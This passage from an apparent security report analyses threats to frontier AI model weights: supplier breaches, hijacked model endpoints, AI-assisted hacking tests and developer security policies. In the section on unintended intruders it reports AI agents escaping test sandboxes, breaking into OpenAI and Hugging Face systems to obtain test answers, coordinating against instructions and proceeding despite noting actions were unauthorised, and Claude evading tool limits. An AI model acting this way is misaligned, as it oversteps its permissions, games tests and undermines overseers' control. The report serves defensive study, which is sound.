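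RAND included distillation among its 38 routes and defined its subject as the "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights. But it scored distillation at only 3, even for OC5. The experts agreed that they were very unsure about AI-specific attacks. If the agencies are right, commercial companies have since made distillation routine, and the 2024 scores now look too low.

An imitation is still worth less than the original model. The copier needs its own model to train, as well as computers and engineers, and the copy may reproduce some abilities better than others. Someone who steals the weights has the complete model immediately. Distillation is therefore weak evidence that defences around the weights fail to prevent theft, but it is a strong reason not to assume that securing the weights also protects the model's capabilities from being copied.

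### Hijacked models

Other attackers are content to use a model that somebody else pays for. In 2026, the security company Symantec put a decoy online that looked like an unprotected AI service. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most of the requests looked for models, tried stolen access keys or searched for exposed settings.

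One group sent the decoy complete instructions for an automated attacker. The hijacked model was supposed to find new victims, steal their data and logins, and install software that earns cryptocurrency, all without human approval. The group would have stayed anonymous while the model's owner paid for the computing. The decoy carried out none of these instructions.

The decoy suggests how large n can be for a system that anyone can reach. With a p of 0.00001, a thousand independent attempts have a 1 percent chance of success, but 127,000 would have about a 72 percent chance. This overstates the danger, because many of the requests were only exploratory and some attackers changed addresses. A decoy that seems unprotected also attracts more follow-up than a locked server would. Even so, strangers are likely to find a test system that a developer has left exposed and forgotten.

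Opportunistic attackers usually target model servers and test systems that ordinary companies have left open, or use stolen keys to commercial accounts. A frontier developer's isolated network cannot protect a customer whose key is stolen. The thief can use a frontier model at the customer's expense and try to use prompts to get around its safeguards, but does not have its weights. The developer or the customer can cancel the key once they notice the theft, which is not possible with a stolen copy of the weights.

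## Attacks through suppliers, vendors and shared software

A stolen customer key gives a thief the use of one account. Taking over a supplier can give an attacker far more, because AI developers let their suppliers install software, deliver machines and store confidential data, and the attacker can misuse those permissions.

RAND's 2024 study listed three supply-chain routes to the weights, and each gets around a strong perimeter in its own way:

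- Services and equipment the organisation uses, such as servers, office software and the tools that manage staff accounts. Security systems let their updates in because the developer wants them.
- Code built into the product. AI companies write much of their software on top of open-source libraries, some of them maintained by volunteers. A library runs with the same rights as the developer's own code around it.
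- Vendors with access to information. An analytics service or a training-data company keeps the developer's data on its own machines, so a thief can take it without touching the developer's network.

People at every skill level attack through suppliers. RAND's 2024 report gave amateurs low scores for attacks through services and equipment, but the 2026 panel on algorithmic insights thought even amateurs could feasibly use compromised supplier software. This may be because one skilled person can tamper with a popular package or steal a vendor's files, and less skilled people can then use the result. In January 2022 Lapsus$, the group that included teenagers, got into the login company Okta through a contractor that handled customer support.

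The risk also grows with the number of suppliers. If a developer has 100 suppliers, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach that year is about 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If only three of them can reach anything close to the weights, the chance of a breach among those three is about 3 percent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a developer should expect supplier breaches and restrict what each supplier can reach. Treating breaches as independent is also optimistic, because many suppliers depend on the same open-source packages and a single tampered package can affect many of them at once.

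### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

SolarWinds, an American company, sells network-management software called Orion. Between March and June 2020 it unknowingly sent out Orion updates that contained a backdoor, or hidden way in. It told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that fewer than 18,000 customers might have installed the updates. The White House later said the attackers had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. The security company FireEye found the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating a theft of its own tools.

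The attackers exposed thousands of organisations with one piece of tampering, then pursued fewer than 1 percent of them. This supports the inclusion argument, because a state was able to attack in bulk as well as any criminal gang. But the victims included government agencies that had prepared for foreign spies, and their preparations did not keep out an update from a trusted supplier. The updates carried SolarWinds's valid digital signature, so customers who checked the software's source would correctly confirm that it came from SolarWinds and still install the backdoor.

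XZ Utils is a free compression tool included in most versions of the Linux operating system. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to a backdoor in the two latest releases of XZ Utils and reported it on a public security mailing list on 29 March. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to the project for more than two years and become one of its maintainers. Nobody has publicly established who that was.

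The tampered releases had mostly reached test and development editions of Linux, so few working systems were exposed. The attacker is also hard to place on RAND's scale. Years of patience suggest a state, but the work may have needed only one or two skilled people and very little money. A buyer could not have vetted Jia Tan as a supplier in the usual way, since the project had no sales contract and most of its users had never heard of it.

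### OpenAI and Mixpanel

The supplier incidents that AI developers have disclosed since 2025 were much smaller than SolarWinds, and none is known to have exposed weights. The reason the weights stayed safe varied between incidents.

OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to measure activity on the website for its API, which lets customers' software call OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel learned on 9 November 2025 that an attacker had entered part of its systems and exported a dataset. The data could include customers' names, email addresses, rough locations, browser details and account identifiers. Most of those affected were API users, but OpenAI clarified in December that they also included a limited number of ChatGPT users. The attacker did not get chats, passwords, API keys or payment details.

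The weights were safe because Mixpanel had no need for them. OpenAI found no evidence of any effect outside Mixpanel's systems. It warned customers to expect phishing, stopped using Mixpanel, began wider reviews of its vendors and raised its security requirements for all of them. None of these measures requires state-level defences, and RAND asks for reviews of vendors' security at SL2.

Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, but handed over the affected dataset only on 25 November, 16 days after discovering the intrusion. OpenAI published its notice the next day. Better monitoring at OpenAI could not have shortened the 16-day wait, because the theft took place on Mixpanel's machines.

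### From a shared package to Claude Mythos

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes a chain of breaches from LiteLLM to Mercor, a start-up involved in AI training, and then to Anthropic. Mercor handles data from companies that build models, and some of them were reconsidering their contracts with it.

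The same article cites an allegation, reported by TechCrunch, that LiteLLM's troubles stemmed from fake security certifications from the provider Delve. A certification does not keep attackers out of a system, so even if the allegation is true, the fake certifications would mainly have given LiteLLM's users false confidence.

The chain ended with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies because of its skill at finding software flaws. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model. They combined the access of one member, an Anthropic contractor, with information from the Mercor breach. The group reportedly used Mythos continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg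 published its story.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It had found no evidence that the activity went beyond that environment or affected its internal systems, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. Tom's Hardware wrote that Anthropic itself "was breached", which Anthropic has not confirmed.

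The reports describe people using Mythos but do not suggest that they copied its weights. The controls on who could use the model failed, but using it did not give people access to the weights. A few unauthorised users would be a minor problem for most products, but this failure mattered because Anthropic had restricted Mythos over what people might do with it.

The case is also hard to classify as one type of attack­er. A contractor counts as an insider, Mercor was a supplier, and the others were apparently hobbyists. The danger came from the combination, as it does when criminal groups hand access to specialists.

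David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. He also said that if "some random Discord online forum" could get in, China already had. He assumes, as the inclusion argument does, that states can use any route open to weaker attackers. That is plausible here, since a state could also recruit a contractor. But it would show only that China could have got in, and Lindner offered no evidence that it did.

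### Test machines that were supposed to be offline

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had left their test environments and compromised real organisations, none of which had noticed. The Record reported that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, Irregular, that had left the machines open to the internet.

The models had been told that their environment was simulated and had no internet access. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents*, neither company knew this was false until extra monitoring revealed it. The earliest incident dated from April, so the mistake probably went unnoticed for months.

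The incidents harmed outsiders, and nobody was attacking Anthropic through Irregular. Anthropic stated that the tests ran on dedicated infrastructure, separate from its internal systems and customer data, and there is no report that anyone obtained weights. The incidents are still relevant to supplier risk, because a supplier's mistake connected machines that the developer believed were isolated. Inexperience is an unlikely explanation, since Irregular specialises in AI security and Thiergart and colleagues thank its chief technology officer as a contributor in the draft SL5 standard.

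### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

Four former staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency founded the security start-up Cathedral in 2026. On 26 October it announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. The agents got in through other companies' software for administration, sales, human resources and IT (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached pay details, job offers, meeting transcripts and messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

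Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, human-resources and IT systems, but said it never reached customers' conversations, Claude's responses, source code or model weights. Anthropic's monitoring flagged part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws.

The companies disagree about how serious this was and how Cathedral behaved. Chowdhary describes the test as part of Anthropic's authorised programme for outside researchers, but Anthropic says that Cathedral did not disclose all its testing and exaggerated the implications for national security. Cathedral says that it accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice. Both have something to gain from their version, since Cathedral sells security and investors have valued it at $1.4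 billion, while Anthropic needs its customers' trust. No independent investigator has settled the dispute, and neither the vendors nor the flaws have been named publicly.

Anthropic also said that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before it gave up and turned to the business software (Tangermann, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, 2026). If so, the 12 hours may cover only the successful part of the work. It would also mean that Anthropic's own software was harder to break into than the software it had bought, which is the usual reason for attacking a supplier.

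Whatever separates the business systems from the weights apparently held, but Cathedral did not test it very hard. The researchers deliberately limited what they looked at, so their work can't show how far a thief would have got with the same access and several months. The messages about advanced models also matter because they may have contained technical ideas, which a transfer limit does not protect.

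An unnamed Trump administration official said that if "a bunch of kids" with a new company could do this, China might not be far behind. Like Lindner, the official reasoned from a weaker attacker to a stronger one. But even if the operation itself was cheap, Cathedral is a poor example of a weak attacker, because it has raised $160 million and works for at least three federal agencies.

### Supplier controls in the draft SL5 standard

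The draft from Thiergart and colleagues asks developers to manage suppliers much more closely than most companies do.

| Control | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Inventory | A list of all suppliers, with what each one provides and a rating of how critical it is |
| Assessment | Continuous review of every supplier against the same criteria, including security, quality and trustworthiness |
| Subcontractors | Contracts that pass security requirements down the chain, with checks on suppliers' own suppliers |
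| Approved lists | Use of qualified bidders and manufacturers, to keep out counterfeit parts |
| Component testing | Inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with techniques such as X-rays and electrical tests |
| AI chips | Tests on a sample before acceptance, to confirm that the security features work |
| Outside developers | Vetting of suppliers' key staff under the same five sensitivity levels as employees |

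The criticality rating depends on which of the developer's systems use the product. Mixpanel's analytics and Anthropic's sales software would probably be rated low, because no system that holds weights should depend on them. Those ratings would be right for protecting weights, but the strictest checks would then apply to other products, and incidents like these two would probably continue.

Most of the supplier entries refer readers to existing NIST guidance, which the draft applies mainly to hardware. This emphasis suits its purpose, because chips take years to design and developers can't add security features to them after delivery. Someone who can alter a chip during manufacture could also install a backdoor that bypasses every other mechanism.

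Testing a sample is a weak defence against that kind of tampering. If a supplier delivers 10,000 chips and someone has altered ten of them, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10 percent chance of including an altered chip, and the test would still have to recognise it. Sampling is much better at finding a fault that every chip shares, such as a security feature that doesn't work as advertised, and the draft uses it for this purpose.

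Approved lists don't protect a developer when an approved supplier is compromised, and SolarWinds was an approved supplier to many of its victims. A contract also can't impose security requirements on someone who never signed one, such as Jia Tan. For critical components with unacceptable supplier risk, the draft suggests that developers build their own or have them made to order. A developer could do that for a few small components, but hardly for an operating system or all the libraries used in training a model.

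### Screening data from outside

Thiergart and colleagues treat outside data as another supply that attackers can tamper with before it arrives. In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in public text so that a model trained on it later misbehaves. An attacker can also put instructions in a file to mislead an AI model that reads it, including a model that checks code for security problems. Tampering with both software and training data could do more damage than tampering with either alone.

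Under the draft, everything from outside first goes to a staging area. Automated screening covers all data a model might take in, including training text, prompts, code, images, audio and video, with stricter thresholds for riskier material such as training data. Flagged material stays in quarantine, and people review all or a sample of it.

The draft permits sampling because of the volume of data. If a training set has a billion documents and the screening flags 0.1 percent of them, reviewers have a million documents to read. At one minute each, that is about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work for one person. Reviewers can hire help or sample the flagged documents, but neither would catch a harmful document that the screening missed.

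The draft calls robust detection of such content "an open research problem" and requires developers to invest in the research, without assuming that it will succeed. A developer could therefore follow every rule on incoming data and still admit something harmful. The inclusion argument needs the list, when fully implemented, to close attack routes completely, and it does not do so for at least this one.

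### What an isolated network changes

An isolated network removes some supplier risks. No analytics service or sales tool connects to it, so an attacker who takes over one of their vendors gets no closer to the weights. A backdoor that waits for instructions over the internet, as the one in Orion did, cannot communicate with its operators.

The developer still has to bring in software, chips and data, and occasionally a technician for repairs. The draft requires an escort to stay with outside technicians at all times and log what they do. The rule that only approved code may run in a weight enclave adds another check, because the developer tests each program before signing it. But the reviewer may miss a backdoor, as users of XZ Utils did, and the signed program would then be allowed to run whether a state or an amateur had planted the backdoor.

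Isolation helps more against theft than against sabotage. To steal the weights, malicious code that arrives with a software update must get a huge file out, either past the outbound transfer limit or on physical media that someone carries. Code meant to do damage doesn't have to send anything out. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant even though the plant's control systems were reportedly cut off from the internet. Isolation therefore removes much of the supplier risk of theft and leaves the developer with fewer deliveries to check, but it mostly shifts the risk of sabotage to those deliveries.

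All of this assumes that the network is isolated. Anthropic and Irregular wrongly believed that their test machines were, and a written design would not have revealed the mistake. The NIST control behind the draft's transfer limit calls for organisations to test whether data can get out, but the draft does not specify how often.

Isolation also lets a developer wait, for example 60 days, before bringing in any new version of a program, so that other users may find a backdoor first. That would have been long enough for XZ Utils, where Freund reported the problem 34 days after the first tampered release, but far too short for SolarWinds, whose backdoor stayed hidden for more than eight months. Waiting also delays security fixes, although fewer people can reach an unfixed flaw on an isolated network. A developer could exempt urgent fixes from the wait, but an attacker who controls a supplier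 can label a tampered update as urgent.

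## Whether AI gives weaker attackers the skill of states

RAND's classes of attacker are based on the assumption that skill costs money, and their budgets run from $1,000 for an amateur to $1 billion for a state's top-priority operation. In 2024, attackers who wanted more skill mostly had to train or hire people. Now they can get some of it by paying to use an AI model.

### The Zero Energy test

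In November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran the strongest public test of whether AI gives weaker attackers the skill of states. According to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help.

The network, Zero Energy, imitates the computer systems of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI had planted a weak route in its earlier networks for models to find, but not in this one. AISI also followed many standard defensive practices and had experts review the design. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that both models did original security research and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its test networks before.

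| Model | Network | Successful runs | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones (weakly defended, planted route) | 3 of 10 | not given | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |

The costs and times come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The single fastest run took the five hours in the title and cost about $50. When AISI reported the Mythos result in April, no other model had finished even the easier network.

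Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the safeguards that make the public version refuse or limit help with hacking. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team watching, so the models never had to hide from anyone. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no login details, but they were roughly in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold. AISI plans to test attacks from outside and from a foothold separately.

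Other conditions could have helped or hindered the models. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search. They had no internet access. AISI thinks the models can probably do more than the test could show.

The perfect scores also come from few runs. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 78 percent, it would still have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding 12 times out of 12 (0.78¹²). More importantly, all 12 runs were against the same network, so they are weak evidence of how many other companies' networks the model could compromise.

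### What $168 buys

RAND assumes that an amateur attacker (OC1) has a budget of $1,000 and several days. That budget would pay for five runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median cost, and a run fits easily into the time. Money may no longer separate amateurs from professional teams in one valuable skill, finding a way through a reasonably well-defended company network.

The comparison doesn't place the model at a particular level on RAND's scale, because nobody has published results for human teams attacking Zero Energy. Thesis9 points out that some coverage compared the fastest run's five hours with the five months AISI spent building the network, which doesn't show how long human attackers would need.

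The $168 also buys only part of an operation. RAND's amateur starts with no access to the target, whereas the models started inside. Twelve of RAND's 38 routes to the weights involve physical access or human intelligence, such as a break-in or a bribe. A model can draft a persuasive message to an employee, but it cannot carry a disk out of a building. A subscription to a model also doesn't provide a state's ability to intercept communications or the access that a state has spent decades acquiring.

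Stealing weights also takes patience. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours to break in, but sending 2 terabytes of weights through a 10-megabit-per-second connection takes 18.5 days. The thief has to remain undetected all that time, and Zero Energy had no defenders, so it didn't test whether the model could.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports a limit to the models' skill on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that includes finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the Easy challenges, 30 percent of the Medium ones and 39 percent of the Hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved an Elite challenge, so GPT-6 Astra still lacked some of the expertise that RAND attributes to states.

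An amateur cannot buy the version that AISI tested. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and vets people who want broader access for security work. Attackers can look for ways around those safeguards, or use open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber ability, and later measured a smaller gap. It cautioned that this does not show whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps.

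If they followed within 6 to 10 months, an open equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between May and September 2027. The SL5 Task Force hopes developers will have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so attackers might have an unrestricted equivalent well before developers have the strongest defences. Someone who stole GPT-6.2 Astra's weights could use the model without waiting for an open equivalent.

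### Criminals and states using AI

Public reports of real attacks show AI helping weak and strong attackers, mostly through familiar weaknesses.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude Code, its coding agent, against 17 organisations over about three months. SmarterArticles' *No Attacker, No Provider* (2026) describes how the criminal used a stolen login and had the agent search networks, take personal and financial records and work out how much each victim could pay. Some demands exceeded half a million dollars. The operation belongs in RAND's OC1 or OC2 by headcount, but its work would once have suited a ten-person team, which RAND places in OC3.

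Three months later Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the same product against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Claude sometimes invented login details or exaggerated what it had found, so the operators had to check its results. A lone criminal and a state had both relied on the same commercial tool, though the state still supplied its own people, targets and purposes.

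Both accounts come from the company that sells the tool, which can see what its own customers do but not what attackers do with open-weight models on their own machines. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps organisations that suffer attacks, has a wider view. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026), published in November, gives advice on attacks by AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen this rise since September, with organisations in several sectors reporting incidents. Attackers combined software meant for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

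According to the NCSC, these attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave attackers no abilities that a typical attacker lacked. They did make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The field evidence is therefore much stronger for a rise in the number of competent attacks than for amateurs now having the skills of a state.

The evidence is recent and not entirely consistent. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that, as late as 3 November, officials said experts had seen no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. The NCSC's later statement may be consistent with this, because attackers can use AI to try old weaknesses more often without exploiting the new ones. The agency's chief, Richard Horne, said the danger was "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". Four weeks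 later, AISI published a test in which models did original research to break in, and NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in frontier models changes the risk for all organisations.

### If strong skills spread

If weaker attackers do get the technical skills of states, more defenders would need controls that RAND reserved for the higher levels. For example, in 2024 RAND gave amateurs a score of only 1 for access to zero-days in quantity. If AI raised amateurs' chance of success above 20 percent, the score would become 2, and RAND's method would place defences against unknown flaws at SL1.

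The change would matter most to organisations that never planned for attacks by states, such as a small AI company or a customer that runs a licensed model on its own machines. Controls that work the same way against any attacker, such as signed software and limits on outgoing data, would become more useful to them. To that extent, AI strengthens the engineering argument for top-tier defences. A developer that has built these defences to stop a state gets more protection against other attackers than RAND's 2024 scores suggest.

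But AI raises attackers' skill much more than the other traits on which they differ. A state team with better software still lacks an engineer's staff pass, and a criminal gang can still try more targets. The engineer may gain the most from AI. Snowden took his files without advanced computer skills, so he was largely limited to what his access and his colleagues' logins allowed. An employee with a capable model could also look for security flaws that lead beyond their own permissions. RAND's experts scored insiders and syndicates together, and an insider helped by AI comes closer to combining the strengths of both in one real person.

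### If skilled attempts become cheap

Lower costs matter even if the best attackers get no better. An attempt with a 5 percent chance of success is a poor investment when it takes a professional team months. At $168 each, 60 such attempts would cost about $10,000, which is the budget RAND assumes for an OC2 attack. At least one would very probably succeed if the attacker spread them across different companies or across neglected systems within a large one.

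Carlini and colleagues (2025) studied the economics of this in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. lucavauda, in *Failure got cheap*, sets out their simplified model of what an attack is worth:

value = (profit per exploit × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit

Take an obscure program with 500 users, where an attacker could make $20 from each. The possible income is $10,000. If finding and using a flaw costs $50,000, the attack loses $40,000 and no sensible criminal attempts it. If the cost falls to $1,000, the same attack makes $9,000. The program's obscurity used to protect its users, and now it doesn't. (These figures are invented.)

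Obscurity protects many of a developer's systems in this way, such as an old test account, an internal tool with a handful of users, or software from a small supplier. Casey Ellis, the founder of the security company Bugcrowd, makes the point about old machines generally. In *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, Ellis (2026) describes an operator who uses AI to turn known flaws into attacks on tens of thousands of targets over lunch, while the organisations under attack wait for budgets and approvals. This is a scenario with no measured rate of success, but the slow repairs in Verizon's data suggest that such an operator would find plenty of unrepaired flaws.

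Defenders can use the same models. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. He writes that a skilled, well-funded team could already get into any organisation it wanted, so organisations have more to gain from AI than such attackers do. He also notes that attackers had not transformed their operations even though AI that could write deceptive messages had been available for years.

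Saxe wrote in July, before the rise the NCSC reported. His point is also about skilled teams, so it applies less to amateurs. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's David Chismon took the opposite view in September, arguing that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an automated attempt breaks something, but a company that lets an AI agent change the company's systems may cause an outage.

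Frontier developers are among the defenders best placed to benefit, since they have the models, the computing power and the engineers. But they still have to install the fixes, which takes longer on an isolated network. Until they do, a model that finds 1,000 flaws in a day helps attackers as well as defenders.

### AI agents as unintended intruders

AI agents can also break into systems without being asked to. An agent working for a developer may be highly skilled and have legitimate access to the developer's machines, but have no hostile sponsor. Such an agent is hard to place in one of RAND's classes because its team may be hundreds of copies of itself and its budget is what the developer spends on computing.

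The clearest case happened at OpenAI in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents taking an internal cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model carried out most of the activity. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the test and called the incident "unprecedented", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

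The agents were trying to get answers to the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Most agents already had the answer they needed, but misunderstood how OpenAI would grade it and carried on. The agents shared discoveries and divided up the work, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

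They used login details left exposed on the internet, which any amateur could have found, as well as previously unknown software flaws. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. A defender who sorted attackers by skill would have expected these methods from different groups.

OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who led the response to a related security problem in early July did not know how significant that access was. A security alert exposed the wider activity on 19 July, 54 days after the first forbidden access. At 10 megabits per second, 54 days of continuous transfer could send out 2 terabytes almost three times, though the agents were not connected the whole time.

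Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, as well as OpenAI, reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July and then searched its records more widely. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered a real system after being told that it was in a simulation. AISI explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it paused its riskiest tests after agents with internet access went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people.

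All these agents were taking hacking tests, but agents doing ordinary work may not behave better. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes Claude running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting data that required a fee or access token, and evading limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

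These things happened during tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis and data collection, according to a Korean-language summary by the PyTorchKR community (2026). In most cases Claude could not finish a task as instructed and worked around the restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic thought clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but noted that people give models ambiguous tasks every day. It judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than in the earlier incidents. It still turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm its security and monitoring.

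Experts disagree about how to interpret such behaviour. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, write that the AI safety community has largely seen it as a crisis of alignment, and they look for a middle ground between that community and security specialists. A developer can protect its weights without settling this disagreement, because a transfer limit delays an agent that is sending data out, whatever its reasons.

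Much of OpenAI's response would also help against states. It is building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and tightening control over who and what can reach model weights. This supports Thiergart and colleagues' claim that defences against states overlap with defences against misaligned models.

Measures that rely on human motives and histories don't work on AI agents. An agent has no criminal record to check or foreign contacts to report, and the threat of prison will not deter it. But a developer can read much of an agent's written reasoning, which it can't do with an employee. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that their actions might be unauthorised and then went ahead. OpenAI is now using much more computing power to monitor such reasoning, which would do little to stop a spy or a thief with a stolen password.

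Under the draft SL5 standard, experiments that AI models write and run must stay outside the weight enclaves. The models still have to run inside, because a model can run only on machines that have its weights. A developer therefore can't keep a misaligned model out of the enclave as it would a human intruder, and has to restrict what the surrounding software lets the model do there.

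## Which attackers frontier developers say they defend against

Frontier developers publish policies on managing the risks of their models, and these usually cover protecting the weights. Anthropic's policy, which describes attackers in the most detail, sorts them by their access and methods as well as by strength. Naming only the strongest attacker the company plans to stop would be enough if the defences against that attacker also stopped every weaker one.

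### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. The level comes from Anthropic's own scale, which is separate from RAND's. One part of ASL-3 limits what users can get the model to do, and the other protects the weights. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic had not established that the model needed these protections but could no longer rule it out. The company was concerned that the model might significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

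Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" and lists which attackers this covers.

| Kind of attacker | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals, politically motivated hackers, terrorists and corporate spies | Nearly all | About ten groups with state-level resources or backing that can build novel attacks using zero-days |
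| States | Programmes using broad, untargeted techniques | Programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example through novel attacks or a compromised insider |
| Employees | Those without access to the systems that process the weights | "Sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it, and insiders compromised by a state |

The split between states would fit RAND's ladder, which also ranks operations and can put the same state in several classes. The split between employees does not fit, because ASL-3 excludes an engineer who can request access to the weights, along with foreign intelligence services, but covers organised crime groups. RAND's example of an insider, a senior member of the research team, would probably fall outside ASL-3 too.

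The term "sophisticated insider" is misleading because its definition depends on access rather than skill. Edward Snowden needed no advanced computer skills to take the NSA's files, but an administrator with similar access to Anthropic's weights would count as a sophisticated insider.

Anthropic left the strongest attackers out of ASL-3 because it expected tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. A state that already has weapons scientists gains little from a model that can teach the basics, whereas a terrorist group might gain a lot. ASL-3 therefore starts with the weaker attackers, which is the reverse of planning for the strongest and assuming the rest are covered. This reasoning has a gap, because a thief who gains little from the weights can still sell them or post them online for people who would gain more.

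A company could also keep a promise to resist "most" attackers without stopping the rare, capable ones. Suppose criminals make 990 attempts to steal the weights in a year and states make ten. If the company stops all of the criminals' attempts but none of the states', it has stopped 99 percent of the total.

### What Anthropic put in place

Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls for ASL-3. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Company computers block programs that are not on an approved list, and changes to the most sensitive code need extra reviews and a cryptographic signature.

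Anthropic also introduced what it described as preliminary limits on outbound data transfers. It hoped eventually to make them strict enough that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had broken into much of the rest of its systems. To set the limits, the company had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect intruders.

About 5.2 percent of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent the company expected to need. Its list of unfinished work included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". Such gaps matter a great deal, since the NSA and Microsoft both suffered major losses where they had not applied a control they already knew about.

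Anthropic does not promise to stop attackers it calls "out of scope", but some of its ASL-3 controls might. Two-person approval applies to the "sophisticated" insiders, who can request access to the weights. A transfer limit would slow a state as much as a criminal. When it announced ASL-3, Anthropic said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

### How the wording on insiders changed

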